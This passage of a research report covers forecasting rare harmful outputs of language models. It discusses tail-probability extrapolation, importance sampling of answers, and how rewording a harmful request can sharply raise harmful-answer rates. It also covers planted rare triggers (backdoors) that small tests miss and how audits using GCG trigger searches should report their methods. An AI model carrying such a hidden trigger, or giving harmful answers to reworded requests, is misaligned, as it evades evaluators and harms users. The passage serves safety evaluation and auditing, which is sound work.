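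| 1 in 100,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |

The researchers tested this on Claude models with prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, which suggests that some missed by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, forecast too low 72% of the time.

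In most of these tests, the behavior was one specific sentence, whose probability is easy to compute. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model gives any harmful answer by applying importance sampling to its answers instead of its inputs. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct the estimate for that change. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

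Their results also show how uneven the landscape can be. They had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Replacing "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" with "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. This was the most harmful of the 25 versions, and the check used 10,000 ordinary samples, too few to confirm a rate as low as one in a million. Even so, a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence about other wordings.

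A forecast can still be accurate despite this unevenness if the test contains the same mix of prompts as the deployment. Angell and colleagues made accurate forecasts after randomly assigning 30% of the reworded requests to the test and 70% to a simulated deployment. But most of the original questions probably had versions in both groups, so the study did not check whether the forecasts hold for new subjects.

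### When the tail contains something new

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two assumptions behind the forecast: that the highest scores continue along the same line, and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that will score highest in deployment. A rare trigger violates the second assumption. If one prompt in a hundred million contains the trigger, a test of a million prompts probably has none, so the line describes only prompts without it. A deployment of ten billion prompts has about a hundred that contain it.

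The forecast can fail on real prompts even when nobody has planted a trigger. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 63, even though the simulated deployment had only about eight times as many prompts as the test.

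The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. In a game where users try to extract a password from the model, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But the training data included the rare, high-risk prompts that small tests usually missed, so the method is unlikely to help with a trigger that nobody has thought to include.

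### What an audit should report

For someone else to judge a failed search, the auditor needs to state:

- the objective, and how planted triggers score on it
- the neighbor rule, including the length and position of the text that the search could change
- the budget, in model runs, and the rule for stopping
- the number of independent restarts, where the starting points came from, and the best score from each
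- the controls, with the number recovered for each trigger width and training setting, and the number of false alarms on clean models
- whether success meant producing the behavior or recovering the planted trigger

An audit that uses random sampling should also state the source of the prompts and the number of answers per prompt.

ToxScreen is a benchmark, not an audit of a model in use, but it illustrates the search details an audit could report. Hughes and colleagues state the objective, suffix length and success criterion for their GCG searches. Their settings imply a budget of at most 76,800 candidates per search, and a patience setting of 40 ends unproductive searches early.

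An auditor might report that 100 independent climbs found nothing in the suspect model. The same procedure recovered 18 of 20 one-token controls and none of 20 three-token controls. A one-token trigger like the controls would then be much less likely than before. For three-token triggers, the recovery rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 14%, so the failed search should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether the model has one.
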